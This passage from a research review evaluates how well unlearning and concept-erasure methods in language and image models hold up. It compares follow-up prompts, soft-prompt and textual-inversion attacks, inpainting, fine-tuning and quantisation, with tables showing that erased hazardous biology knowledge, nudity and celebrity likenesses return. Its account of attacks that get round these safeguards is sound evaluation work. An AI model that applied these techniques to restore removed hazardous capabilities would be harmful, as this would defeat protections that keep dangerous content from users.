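RMU's strong result here is surprising, because attacks succeeded most often against it in Gupta and colleagues' study. It also had the lowest Forget Quality of the four models they attacked, so it may have unlearned less to begin with. The tests differ too, since the model states facts in its own words in TOFU but picks a letter in WMDP. Jang and colleagues found that only 40% of the RMU model's replies were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were correct. They scored every other reply as a random guess, at 25%. The overall score of about 30% therefore combines accuracy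 of about 40% on real answers with the 25% assigned to replies that contained no answer.

Jang and colleagues found that the probabilities of the four letters closely matched the written answers, and concluded that bad formatting was not masking the models' knowledge. But a model that can't pick the right letter may still favour the right answer. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this on 23 unlearned models with WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

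### Asking the model to think again

Many users ask follow-up questions with no intention of attacking the model. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, studied how such questions affect unlearned models. They applied gradient ascent, NPO and RMU separately to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-Beta, and tested the models on WMDP's biology questions.

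In one experiment, they told the model whenever its first answer was wrong and asked it to try again. The Llama model treated with NPO rose from 24.9% to 69.7%. Much of that rise comes from the hint, because someone who guesses at random and learns which guesses were wrong has three options left. Their expected final score is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.50$$

The NPO model was still about 20 points above that. In another version of the experiment, Pan and Wang gave no hint and only asked the model to reconsider its answer, so random guessing would still score 25%.

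| Model | First answer | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no unlearning | 66.9% | 65.5% |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama, NPO with retain term | 25.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Zephyr, no unlearning | 62.8% | 55.3% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7% | 25.1% |
| Zephyr, NPO with retain term | 25.5% | 36.6% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1% | 29.2% |

All six unlearned models scored near the guessing rate at first, and a benchmark with one question at a time would have rated most of them about equally. After one neutral follow-up, the two Llama models treated with NPO got about half the questions right. Reconsidering did not help the original models, so the gain was not just a general benefit of a second try.

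The models that didn't recover may have stopped responding to the request to reconsider. The Zephyr model treated with plain NPO changed only 1.2% of its answers when asked, compared with 35.4% for the original model. Stronger unlearning reduced recovery, but it also made the models less likely to revise any answer. Pan and Wang take this as a sign of rigid behaviour more than of lost knowledge.

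The researchers also tested whether earlier conversation affects accuracy. A simulated user asked the model several questions and corrected its mistakes before the researchers scored its answer to one new question. This raised the accuracy of the Llama models treated with NPO by 4 to 8 points. Earlier questions about sociology helped about as much as those about biology, so the gain probably didn't come from hints about the forgotten subject. The original Llama model also improved, by up to 7 points.

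After RMU unlearning, the Llama model's score on general-knowledge questions fell from 55.2% to 23.0% when the questions followed a few turns of conversation about hazardous biology, the unlearned subject. Its score rose after a conversation about sociology. Discussing the unlearned subject seems to disrupt everything that follows, which fits the description of RMU as flooding the model's internal signal with noise.

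Pan and Wang tested only two mid-sized models, with multiple-choice questions and fixed wordings. But their follow-ups are things ordinary users say every day, so a developer could easily add them to an average-case test.

### When one attack fails and another succeeds

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* compared attacks with different levels of access on the same models. It used an improved gradient-guided search, which needs the weights, and two automated attacks that only send text and read replies. OrthoGrad, one of the unlearning methods tested, adjusts its training steps to avoid disturbing retained knowledge. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 69.1% to 27.4%. Accuracy was 24.7% under both text-only attacks, just below the guessing rate. The gradient-guided search raised it to 62.5%.

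Suitable text could bring back most of the lost accuracy. But a tester who had run only the two text-only attacks would have seen both fail, and the model would have looked thoroughly robust.

The two failed attacks may not have tested the model's knowledge. Scores of 24.67% and 24.74% recur across several methods and attacks, as expected if the models gave the same letter every time. A long or unusual prompt can make a damaged model do this, and its score then provides very little evidence of the knowledge it retains.

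Attacks with more access to the model didn't always recover more. On the Zephyr model treated with ELM, the gradient-guided search raised accuracy from 26.6% to 49.3%, but a text-only attack that builds up over several turns reached 54.1%. A tester therefore can't assume that the attack with the most access covers the others.

Successful attacks need checking too. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that only 40% to 47% of the answers "recovered" on WMDP looked genuine when someone read them. The rest contained contradictory reasoning or broken text. An attack can also put clues to the answer into the prompt, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports dropping one automated search for that reason.

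### Why failed attacks are weak evidence

When a developer says that no prompt can bring out the content, that claim can be tested on only some prompts. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{100}$ different 20-token prompts.

Failed attacks also don't put an upper bound on the leak rate the way a random sample of ordinary prompts does. Attackers choose prompts they expect to work, and no fixed distribution describes the prompts they will come up with next year. A thousand failed attempts with one kind of attack may therefore provide almost no evidence about whether another kind would work.

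How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on how good the attack is at finding leaks. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that some permitted prompt brings out the content, and let $s$ be the chance that the test finds such a prompt if one exists. If the test finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$p' = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 80%. A test that finds 95% of such leaks would lower it to 17%, but one that finds 30% would lower it only to 74%. Published studies rarely estimate $s$. A tester could do so by running the same attacks on models that are known to hold the content and hide it, such as the deliberately suppressed reference models in *Compared to What?*

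*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) shows that a good result can establish little without such an estimate. It describes a method that detects forbidden subjects while the model is running. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy stayed at or below 0.25%, both under a handful of rewordings and when the researchers sampled up to 64 answers to each question. If the questions kept their four options, random guessing would score 25%, so a score a hundred times lower would mean that the system was blocking answers. The result would then show only that these attacks didn't get past the block.

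A failed attack is better evidence for an unlearning method when the same attack has worked on other models. The gradient-guided search in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* raised the biology scores of four unlearned Llama models by 16 to 35 points, but it raised the RMU model's score by only 3, to 28.1%. This result still covers only one general-purpose search, and an attacker who knew that the developer had used RMU could design one specifically to defeat it.

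## What do soft-prompt attacks recover in image and language models?

An attacker who types a prompt can use only the tokens in the model's vocabulary. With a soft prompt, the attacker gives the model vectors directly, so an optimiser can try inputs that nobody could type. Most of the published evidence on these attacks comes from image generators.

### How an optimiser tunes a vector

A model looks up each token of a prompt in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the table has about 49,000 vectors of 768 numbers each. The text encoder accepts any vector of that length, including those that match no token.

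Textual inversion searches the space between the words. Its inventors wanted to let people personalise an image generator, so that a user could supply a few pictures of their own cat and get a new "word" for it. The user adds a made-up word $c_*$ to the vocabulary, and an optimiser looks for the vector $v$ that represents it best:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

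Here $z_t$ is an example picture after the optimiser has added noise $\epsilon$, $t$ marks how much noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of that noise. This is the generator's training loss, but textual inversion keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and changes only the 768 numbers in $v$. If an erased model can still paint like Van Gogh, the optimiser may find a vector that makes it do so, even though the words "Van Gogh" no longer do.

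### Who can use a soft prompt

Tuning a vector requires the model's weights, as does a gradient-guided search for text. Anyone who has downloaded the model can tune a vector and submit it. A customer of a service that accepts uploaded vectors could submit one that somebody else tuned on a copy of the same model. Ordinary chat and image services don't provide the weights and accept only text, so their users can neither tune a vector nor submit one.

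Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, assumed an attacker who has the weights, knows the erasure method and can find example pictures of the concept, but may not change the weights. They ruled out changing the weights because someone who can retrain the model could simply teach it the concept again. With the weights fixed, whatever the model draws must come from the weights or the input. A real attacker who has the weights can change them, so soft prompts are more useful as a test than as a forecast of what attackers will do.

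### The first attacks on erased models

Pham and colleagues attacked all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. Five of them, including ESD and UCE, change the model's weights, and the other two only adjust how it generates each picture. When the prompt named an erased object, a classifier recognised that object in 9.9% of the pictures on average. When a tuned vector replaced the name, the average rose to 57.9%, compared with 77.9% for the original model. The rate rose from 0.2% to 60.1% for ESD and from 2.9% to 59.4% for UCE. For the faces of two film stars, the average across the seven methods rose from 8.2% to 67.1%.

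They concluded that the methods mostly filter inputs, blocking the concept's name and similar prompts but leaving the model able to produce the concept from other vectors. As evidence, they found that vectors tuned on an erased model also worked on the original one, as they would if erasure had left most of the model's responses unchanged.

Pham and colleagues' results vary, although they describe all seven methods as fully circumvented. With Forget-Me-Not, which weakens the image network's attention to a concept's name, the attack raised the figure for parachutes from 2.0% to 93.4% but never brought back a church or a springer spaniel. Some of the models on which the attack failed also drew unrelated subjects badly.

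A soft prompt can make an erased model produce more nudity than the original model did. A detector found about 100 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, an average of 26 in the erased models' pictures and 171 after the attack. The benchmark's prompts often only hint at nudity, while the attack tunes its vector to produce it directly. The count after the attack therefore depends on how strongly the vector steers the model toward nudity as well as on what the model retained.

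A vector might also introduce a concept the model never learned. To check this, Pham and colleagues tried textual inversion on film characters rare or absent in the training data, and on a handwritten digit they had left out of a small model's training data. It worked much worse in both cases. This supports their conclusion, although they judged the results from sample pictures, and some resemblance could still come from the vector.

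In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used soft prompts to attack open-weight language models. The attacks extracted supposedly deleted information from unlearned models across several datasets. They also overcame the models' safety training more efficiently than fine-tuning or text prompts found by search did.

In a language model, the optimiser tunes vectors to raise the probability of some chosen text. If that text is a secret, such as a phone number, the tuning may encode the number in the vectors, so that even a model that was never trained on it outputs it. One vector in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, which can hold 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, while a ten-digit phone number takes about 33. A fairer test tunes the vectors to produce text that doesn't contain the secret, such as the opening of a cooperative answer, or tunes them on some questions and scores them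 on others.

### Soft prompts and searched text on the same models

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. They erased ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with seven methods: UCE, the two variants of ESD, gradient ascent, RECE, Task Vector and STEREO. RECE repeats a UCE-like edit on vectors that still bring the concept back. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original model's weights the opposite way. STEREO searches for attacks and trains the model against them.

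Lu and colleagues tested each model with plain prompts, with textual inversion and with UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses gradients to search for text, as similar attacks on language models do. The first three columns show the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy on concepts the model should still draw.

| Method | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Unrelated concepts |
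|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

On plain prompts, all seven methods looked successful and differed by less than five percentage points. Textual inversion, which tunes an input vector, recovered the concept in 0.6% to 71.2% of pictures, depending on the method. RECE did about as well as gradient ascent against prompts found by searching over text, so a tester who stopped there would have been misled about RECE. Textual inversion recovered the concept in 58.2% of pictures from RECE models and almost none from gradient ascent models.

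Textual inversion recovered less than UnlearnDiffAtk from the gradient ascent and Task Vector models. Textual inversion has to find one vector for the whole concept, while UnlearnDiffAtk fits its text to each prompt separately. The best soft prompt is at least as effective as the best text prompt of the same length, since it can copy that prompt's vectors, but either search can fail to find the best input.

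The methods that resisted both attacks did more damage to the rest of the model. Without any erasure, Stable Diffusion drew unrelated concepts recognisably about 78% of the time. UCE lowered that rate by about 3 percentage points and STEREO by about 25. A model that draws everything badly will also resist attacks, but this explains little of the difference in resistance between the two methods. Under textual inversion, UCE models drew the erased concept 95% as often as they drew unrelated ones, compared with 12% for STEREO.

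### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues propose two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the developer changes how a prompt steers the picture, but the model can still draw the concept. In destruction, the developer makes pictures of the concept improbable under any guidance. A prompt that names the concept still steers the model towards it, but the model produces something similar instead. Destruction should resist attacks better but do more harm to related concepts.

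Lu and colleagues looked for signs of destruction and avoidance by strengthening several erasures in stages and watching what replaced the concept. Gradient ascent and Task Vector models tended to settle on one consistent substitute, which fits destruction. ESD models produced varied pictures, much like those a model generates with no prompt, which fits avoidance. Lu and colleagues caution that avoidance can sometimes yield a consistent substitute too, and that Task Vector and STEREO don't fit neatly into either category.

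Avoidance is a kind of suppression. Destruction is closer to removal but doesn't prove it, because a concept that has become very improbable may still be in the weights.

### Giving the model part of the picture

The attacks above change the prompt's words or their vectors. Lu and colleagues also kept the prompt unchanged and gave the erased model visual input to start from.

In their inpainting test, Lu and colleagues hid the middle fifth of a picture of the concept and had the model fill the gap. A classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the erased models' results, compared with 77.7% of the original model's. These percentages are weak evidence about the erased models, because the classifier saw the whole picture, and four fifths of it came from the tester. They therefore also scored the filled-in patch alone for similarity to the concept's name. Task Vector models scored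 25.9, close to UCE's 26.9, even though they had resisted textual inversion. The original model scored 29.5 and STEREO 22.7. Without a score for a model that never learned the concept, we can't tell how low a score would indicate complete ignorance.

In the completion test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. This is useful only as a test, since anyone who has the original model could use it to finish the picture. Another test, which needed no picture or tuned vectors, added extra noise after every step so that the model might generate a concept it normally doesn't.

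| Method | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task Vector | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

When the original model ran the first ten steps, STEREO models produced the concept in 21.2% of cases, more than three times their rate under textual inversion. When it ran only the first five, the rate was 3.2%. The STEREO weights were the same both times, so the 18-point difference came from the original model running five more steps.

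The unfinished picture can't be the whole explanation, though, because gradient ascent and Task Vector models also started from pictures that the original model had begun, and they rarely completed the concept. The STEREO models must have contributed something, perhaps leftover knowledge of the concept, or perhaps a general ability to sharpen shapes already there, which gradient ascent could have damaged. A model trained without the concept would help separate these explanations, but Lu and colleagues did not test one.

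The noise results need a correction for repeated attempts. Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one that best matched the concept. If a model produces a concept 1% of the time, as ESD-u models did on plain prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 24 independent attempts is $1-0.99^{24}$, or 21%. Repeated attempts could therefore account for much of ESD-u's 27.7%.

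In their appendix, UCE models drew the erased concept in 16.9% of cases with DDPM, a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise at each step. This finding matters more for ordinary users because many image programs let them choose the sampler from a menu. A developer who tests only the default setting may miss leaks that need no attack, just as testing a language model only with greedy decoding can miss them.

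### How much does the supplied picture provide?

Text-free inversion gives the erased model a whole picture of the concept, encoded as starting noise. Some samplers always produce the same result from the same starting noise, so a tester can work backwards from the picture to noise that should produce it. The model then generates from that noise with an empty prompt. *TINA* (2026), which introduced the attack, called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists.

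*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, found a serious problem with that inference. The attack "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of cases and Taylor Swift's face in 88% from a network with random weights, which had never learned to draw anything. The starting noise has as many numbers as the compressed picture (16,384 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 768 in one tuned vector), so it can hold the information needed to produce the picture even when the network contributes none.

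Their remedy uses the fact that adding noise changes the overall size of a picture's numbers at a known rate. If $z_0$ is the compressed picture, $D$ the count of its numbers and $\bar\alpha_t$ the share of the signal left at step $t$, the expected size is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t\rVert^2 = \bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

On the random network, the size fell far below this value. TINA+ penalises such paths, and with this penalty the random network recovered neither Van Gogh nor Swift in any test.

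On STEREO models, the corrected attack still recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% of cases, compared with 4% for textual inversion. For the tench, a fish, the figures were 66% and 2%. Xiang and colleagues take this as evidence that erasure mainly cuts the link between words and pictures. However, their control rules out only a network that has learned nothing. A capable image model might reconstruct a supplied painting in a style it had never seen because it has learned general patterns of brushstrokes and colour. A stricter control would be a good image model trained without any Van Gogh paintings.

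*VisualErase*, a later paper by the same team (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds to this doubt. In its nudity tests, TINA+ scored 42.4% on the original model and 39.0% to 47.5% on models treated with eight earlier erasure methods. Such similar scores can't show whether erasure left the visual knowledge untouched in all eight cases or the attack responds mostly to the picture it receives.

An attack's measured success rate also depends heavily on which model judges the images. In the TINA+ paper, the nudity detector NudeNet counted 97.5% of the attacks on STEREO as successes. The VisualErase team replaced NudeNet with a model that looks for recognisable explicit content, because NudeNet often flagged censored or harmless pictures. With that judge, the rate for the same attack on STEREO was 47.5%, and the rate for textual inversion fell from 16.9% to 0.7%.

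### Which attacks recent methods have faced

Developers of new erasure methods in 2026 routinely report adversarial tests, but not the same ones. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports results under Ring-A-Bell, which generates text prompts without using the erased model's weights. *AEGIS* (2026) reports lower attack success under UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, which both use the model's gradients to search for text.

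Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, used the text attacks Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion in their main tests. Their method, HiRM, changes only the first block of the text encoder. The network that generates the image is unchanged, so it must still contain its visual knowledge, whatever the text attacks show. Someone with the weights could restore the original encoder.

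An unlearning method that resists text attacks may still fail against soft prompts. In the VisualErase experiments, a model trained with AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial prompts during training, produced Van Gogh's style in at most 2% of cases under five text attacks. Textual inversion, a soft-prompt attack, recovered the style in 44% of cases.

In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) tested robustness only on nudity, using UnlearnDiffAtk and textual inversion.

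| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 92% | 79% |
| ESD | 92% | 69% |
| Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring | 83% | 20% |
| DUO | 47% | 1% |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% |

Here the searched text beat the tuned vector on every model. DUO, which trains the model to prefer acceptable pictures, would have looked almost perfectly robust if tested only with textual inversion. Lu and colleagues found the opposite order for UCE, but they tested mainly objects and used a different judge. Chatthee and colleagues acknowledge that their method may still be vulnerable because they designed it mainly to protect other concepts.

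VisualErase has been tested against a wider range of attacks than these: five that search for text, plus textual inversion and TINA+. Its developers train the model, with and without a prompt, to turn pictures of the concept into edited versions that leave it out. No attack recovered Van Gogh's style, and the highest success rate for nudity was 0.1%. The highest rate for Taylor Swift's face was 8%, but the developers inspected the eight pictures counted as successes for text attacks and found that none looked like her. TINA+ succeeded in 6% of cases against VisualErase, compared with 94% against STEREO.

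The same team built VisualErase and TINA+, so an independent group might find weaknesses in VisualErase that the team did not look for. None of the seven attacks changes the model's weights, but anyone who can run textual inversion or TINA+ could instead train the model further.

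## What does further training bring back?

Further training changes an unlearned model's weights, whereas a soft prompt changes only its input. The unlearned content may return after this training. Researchers call this relearning, whether or not the person training the model wanted the content back.

Anyone can train an open-weight model on their own computer or a rented one. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer uploads examples and the company trains a private copy of a model without revealing its weights. Many people use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of extra ones.

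Relearning tests can mislead, because further training can also teach a model the content again. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point to an earlier study that trained an unlearned model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it questions, including some that those books answer. In their own experiments, they trained only on text that did not contain the answers to the test questions.

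### Training on part of the forget set

An attacker might already have some of the unlearned material and want the rest. To simulate this, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a small language model, Phi-1.5, unlearn ten of TOFU's fictional authors. For each author, they picked one book, held back every question that mentioned it, and trained the unlearned model on a sample of the others. Before this training, the model made up a title when asked for a second book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Afterwards, it correctly named "Le Petit Sultan", which was not in the new training text and would be very hard to guess.

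Researchers took a model that had unlearned Harry Potter and trained it further on passages without the words "Hermione" or "Granger", and it began to give her name again. These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light, but worked less well on models that had gone through more unlearning.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ran a similar test on hazardous knowledge. They tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and two versions they made. One used NPO with a retain term, and the other used DPO, a common form of safety training, to make the model refuse questions on the subject. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

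| Method | No attack | 5 forget-set examples | 10 retain-set examples | Optimised prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 49.0% |

Training on five examples from the forget set reversed 94% of RMU's effect on the score. The test has 1,273 questions, and five short texts could not have taught the model the answers to hundreds of them.

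Training on ten examples from the retain set worked nearly as well on RMU, and better than the five forget-set examples on NPO. The retain set contains none of the hazardous material. Łucki and colleagues call these examples unrelated, but they come from general biology. For NPO and DPO, they were also multiple-choice questions like those in the test, so the training may partly have restored the models' ability to answer in that format. The format can't explain the RMU result, because the RMU model trained on ordinary scientific text.

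The last column shows what a well-designed prompt can do without any training. Li and colleagues' search for an optimised prompt had failed against RMU, and the gradient-guided search in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* had little effect on an RMU model. RMU's noise appears only once the model detects a hazardous subject, so Łucki and colleagues searched for text to put before the question that would prevent the detection. They tuned the text on six questions, and it raised accuracy across the whole test by 24 points. The model still wasn't a useful assistant, because it was often wrong and overconfident when it answered in its own words.

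Removing, while the RMU model was running, the directions in its internal signal that unlearning had changed raised its accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. Those directions were found using the original model. Without it, accuracy still reached 52.5% to 54.6%.

### Training on related public text

Few attackers would have a sample of the forget set, but anyone can find general information on related topics such as influenza. Hu and colleagues picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on their subjects, and had GPT write paragraphs of general background that did not answer any test question. They trained unlearned models on these paragraphs, then asked the models 70 questions without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

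GPT-4 gave the original Zephyr-7B an average rating of 5.92. Versions unlearned through LoRA scored between 1 and 1.67, then between 5.08 and 5.2 after training on the public text. Versions unlearned by changing all the weights also recovered, although Hu and colleagues found LoRA unlearning easier to undo. GPT-4's ratings reflect how relevant and useful an answer looks, so they are weaker evidence of correct hazardous knowledge than a count of right answers.

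Recitation is easier to check, because general facts about a character can't teach a model the wording of a particular page. Researchers trained a model to memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then made it unlearn the text. After they trained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, but none of the excerpt's text, the model again completed some passages word for word.

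With further training, Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy, but they could not get the model to complete sentences properly. The training worked much better when they knew which layer RMU had altered.

### How few steps it takes

In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples and the optimiser adjusts the weights once. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that 16 steps or fewer, with at most 128 examples, could undo every tested unlearning method that left the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by more than 25 points.

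They applied the eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved the model at eight stages of unlearning with each method. One model published by other researchers brought the total to 65. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's weights or its internal signals. The most effective tampering was usually fine-tuning on biology papers. The table shows five of the eight unlearning methods. Representation rerouting is related to RMU. The original model scored 70% before any attack.

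| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Only TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, largely withstood the fine-tuning, but its models could barely write fluently.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much unlearned content as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then tried an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the models. They conclude that testers can use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve, even for a model that users can only prompt.

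Fine-tuning plausibly recovers more than prompting does, at least usually. It can weaken whatever blocks the content, which a prompt has to work around, and the optimiser can adjust billions of parameters instead of choosing among tokens. But fine-tuning won't necessarily recover more than the best possible prompt would. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because they all come from one base model and most were saved at different stages of the same eight training runs.

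Łucki and colleagues' results support the pattern on a different base model. Their prefix did much better against RMU than any of the five general-purpose prompt attacks, but fine-tuning still recovered more from all three of their models. However, the estimate from fine-tuning can be very cautious. For representation rerouting, it would put the possible accuracy at 66%, while no prompt attack in the table exceeded 28%. A developer who offers only a chat window could reasonably object to being judged on the higher figure.

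### Erased concepts that return without an attacker

People often fine-tune image generators for harmless reasons, such as learning a new style or drawing certain subjects better. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether such fine-tuning brings erased concepts back. They applied seven erasure methods to two versions of Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the models on randomly chosen images that did not include the erased concept. In one test, they erased 100 celebrities and trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and trained it on pictures of other objects. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

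| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

EraseDiff is the clearest case, because it passed the ordinary test almost perfectly on both tasks and then failed badly after harmless training. SalUn's results on objects are much weaker evidence about relearning, because it had hardly erased the objects in the first place. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the training images as seemingly unrelated, but they came from the same broad category as the erased concepts. Still, a model can't learn what Jennifer Aniston looks like from pictures of other celebrities,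 so her likeness must have come from what the model had kept.

The concepts returned less often in a third test. After the researchers erased Iron Man and trained the models on other characters, he appeared in at most 37% of pictures. They also erased violence, self-harm, hate and harassment together. ESD's rate of unsafe pictures then rose from 54.7% to 84.0% after further training, but ESD had clearly not erased the content to begin with.

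Several conditions made a return more likely:

- **The erasure method.** Methods that fine-tune the model to erase a concept did worse than UCE, which calculates its edit directly. MACE combines the two approaches and fell in between.
- **The number of erased concepts.** With ESD, concepts returned far more strongly when the developer had erased more of them at once. The other six methods showed no such effect.
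- **The weights that the later training changes.** After UCE, LoRA fine-tuning brought nothing back, while fine-tuning all the weights brought back a little.

Very little further training can bring back erased content. After MACE was used to erase ten celebrities, the concepts began to return within 20 training steps on 250 images. Some models also drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car when asked for an aeroplane. A tester who prompts only for the erased objects would miss this.

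UCE's good result doesn't mean that it removed the concepts, because textual inversion recovered more from UCE models than from any others that Lu and colleagues tested. UCE redirects a concept's name. Undoing that redirection would do little to lower the loss when training on other subjects, but textual inversion avoids the name by tuning a vector to use instead. Harmless fine-tuning therefore can't replace a soft-prompt test, even though deliberate fine-tuning usually recovered more than prompts did in Che and colleagues' language models.

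### Compression can have the same effect

Quantisation can also change a model's weights, without any training. It stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values, and people often use it to run large language models on cheaper computers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied it to models that had unlearned the news articles or Harry Potter books in MUSE. When the unlearning method included some protection for knowledge the model was meant to keep, full-precision models still had on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 4-bit quantisation raised this to 83%. Quantising to 8 bits made little difference.

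Those averages compare each model with the original and don't account for what a retain-only model would score. The recitation scores for the news articles show why that matters.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 |
| Retain-only | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.3 | 33.2 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| NPO without retain term | 0.0 | 16.2 |

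After compression, the model treated with NPO and a retain term recited the articles almost as well as the compressed original. Its score was 94% of the way from the compressed retain-only model's score to the compressed original's. For gradient difference, the figure was 41%. NPO without a retain term scored below the compressed retain-only model, but at full precision it had also lost all the knowledge it was meant to keep.

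Zhang and colleagues explain the return by the way rounding works. With $N$ bits, each weight $w$ becomes

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring values and $\max|w|$ is the largest weight in the group. Suppose that the largest weight is 200. The gap is then 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning changed a weight by 0.1, and weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, the chance that rounding gives a different result is about 0.4% at 4 bits and 6.4% at 8 bits. Most of the changes made by unlearning therefore disappear at 4 bits, and the compressed model ends up close to a compressed copy of the original.

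Developers keep the changes that unlearning makes to a model small, because larger ones damage the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the model and compresses it to fit on a laptop may undo the unlearning without knowing it took place.

### Why unlearned content returns

If unlearning leaves the weights close to their original values, further training needs to change them only slightly to restore the content. That would help explain why relearning is fast, but not why some training data work much better than others.

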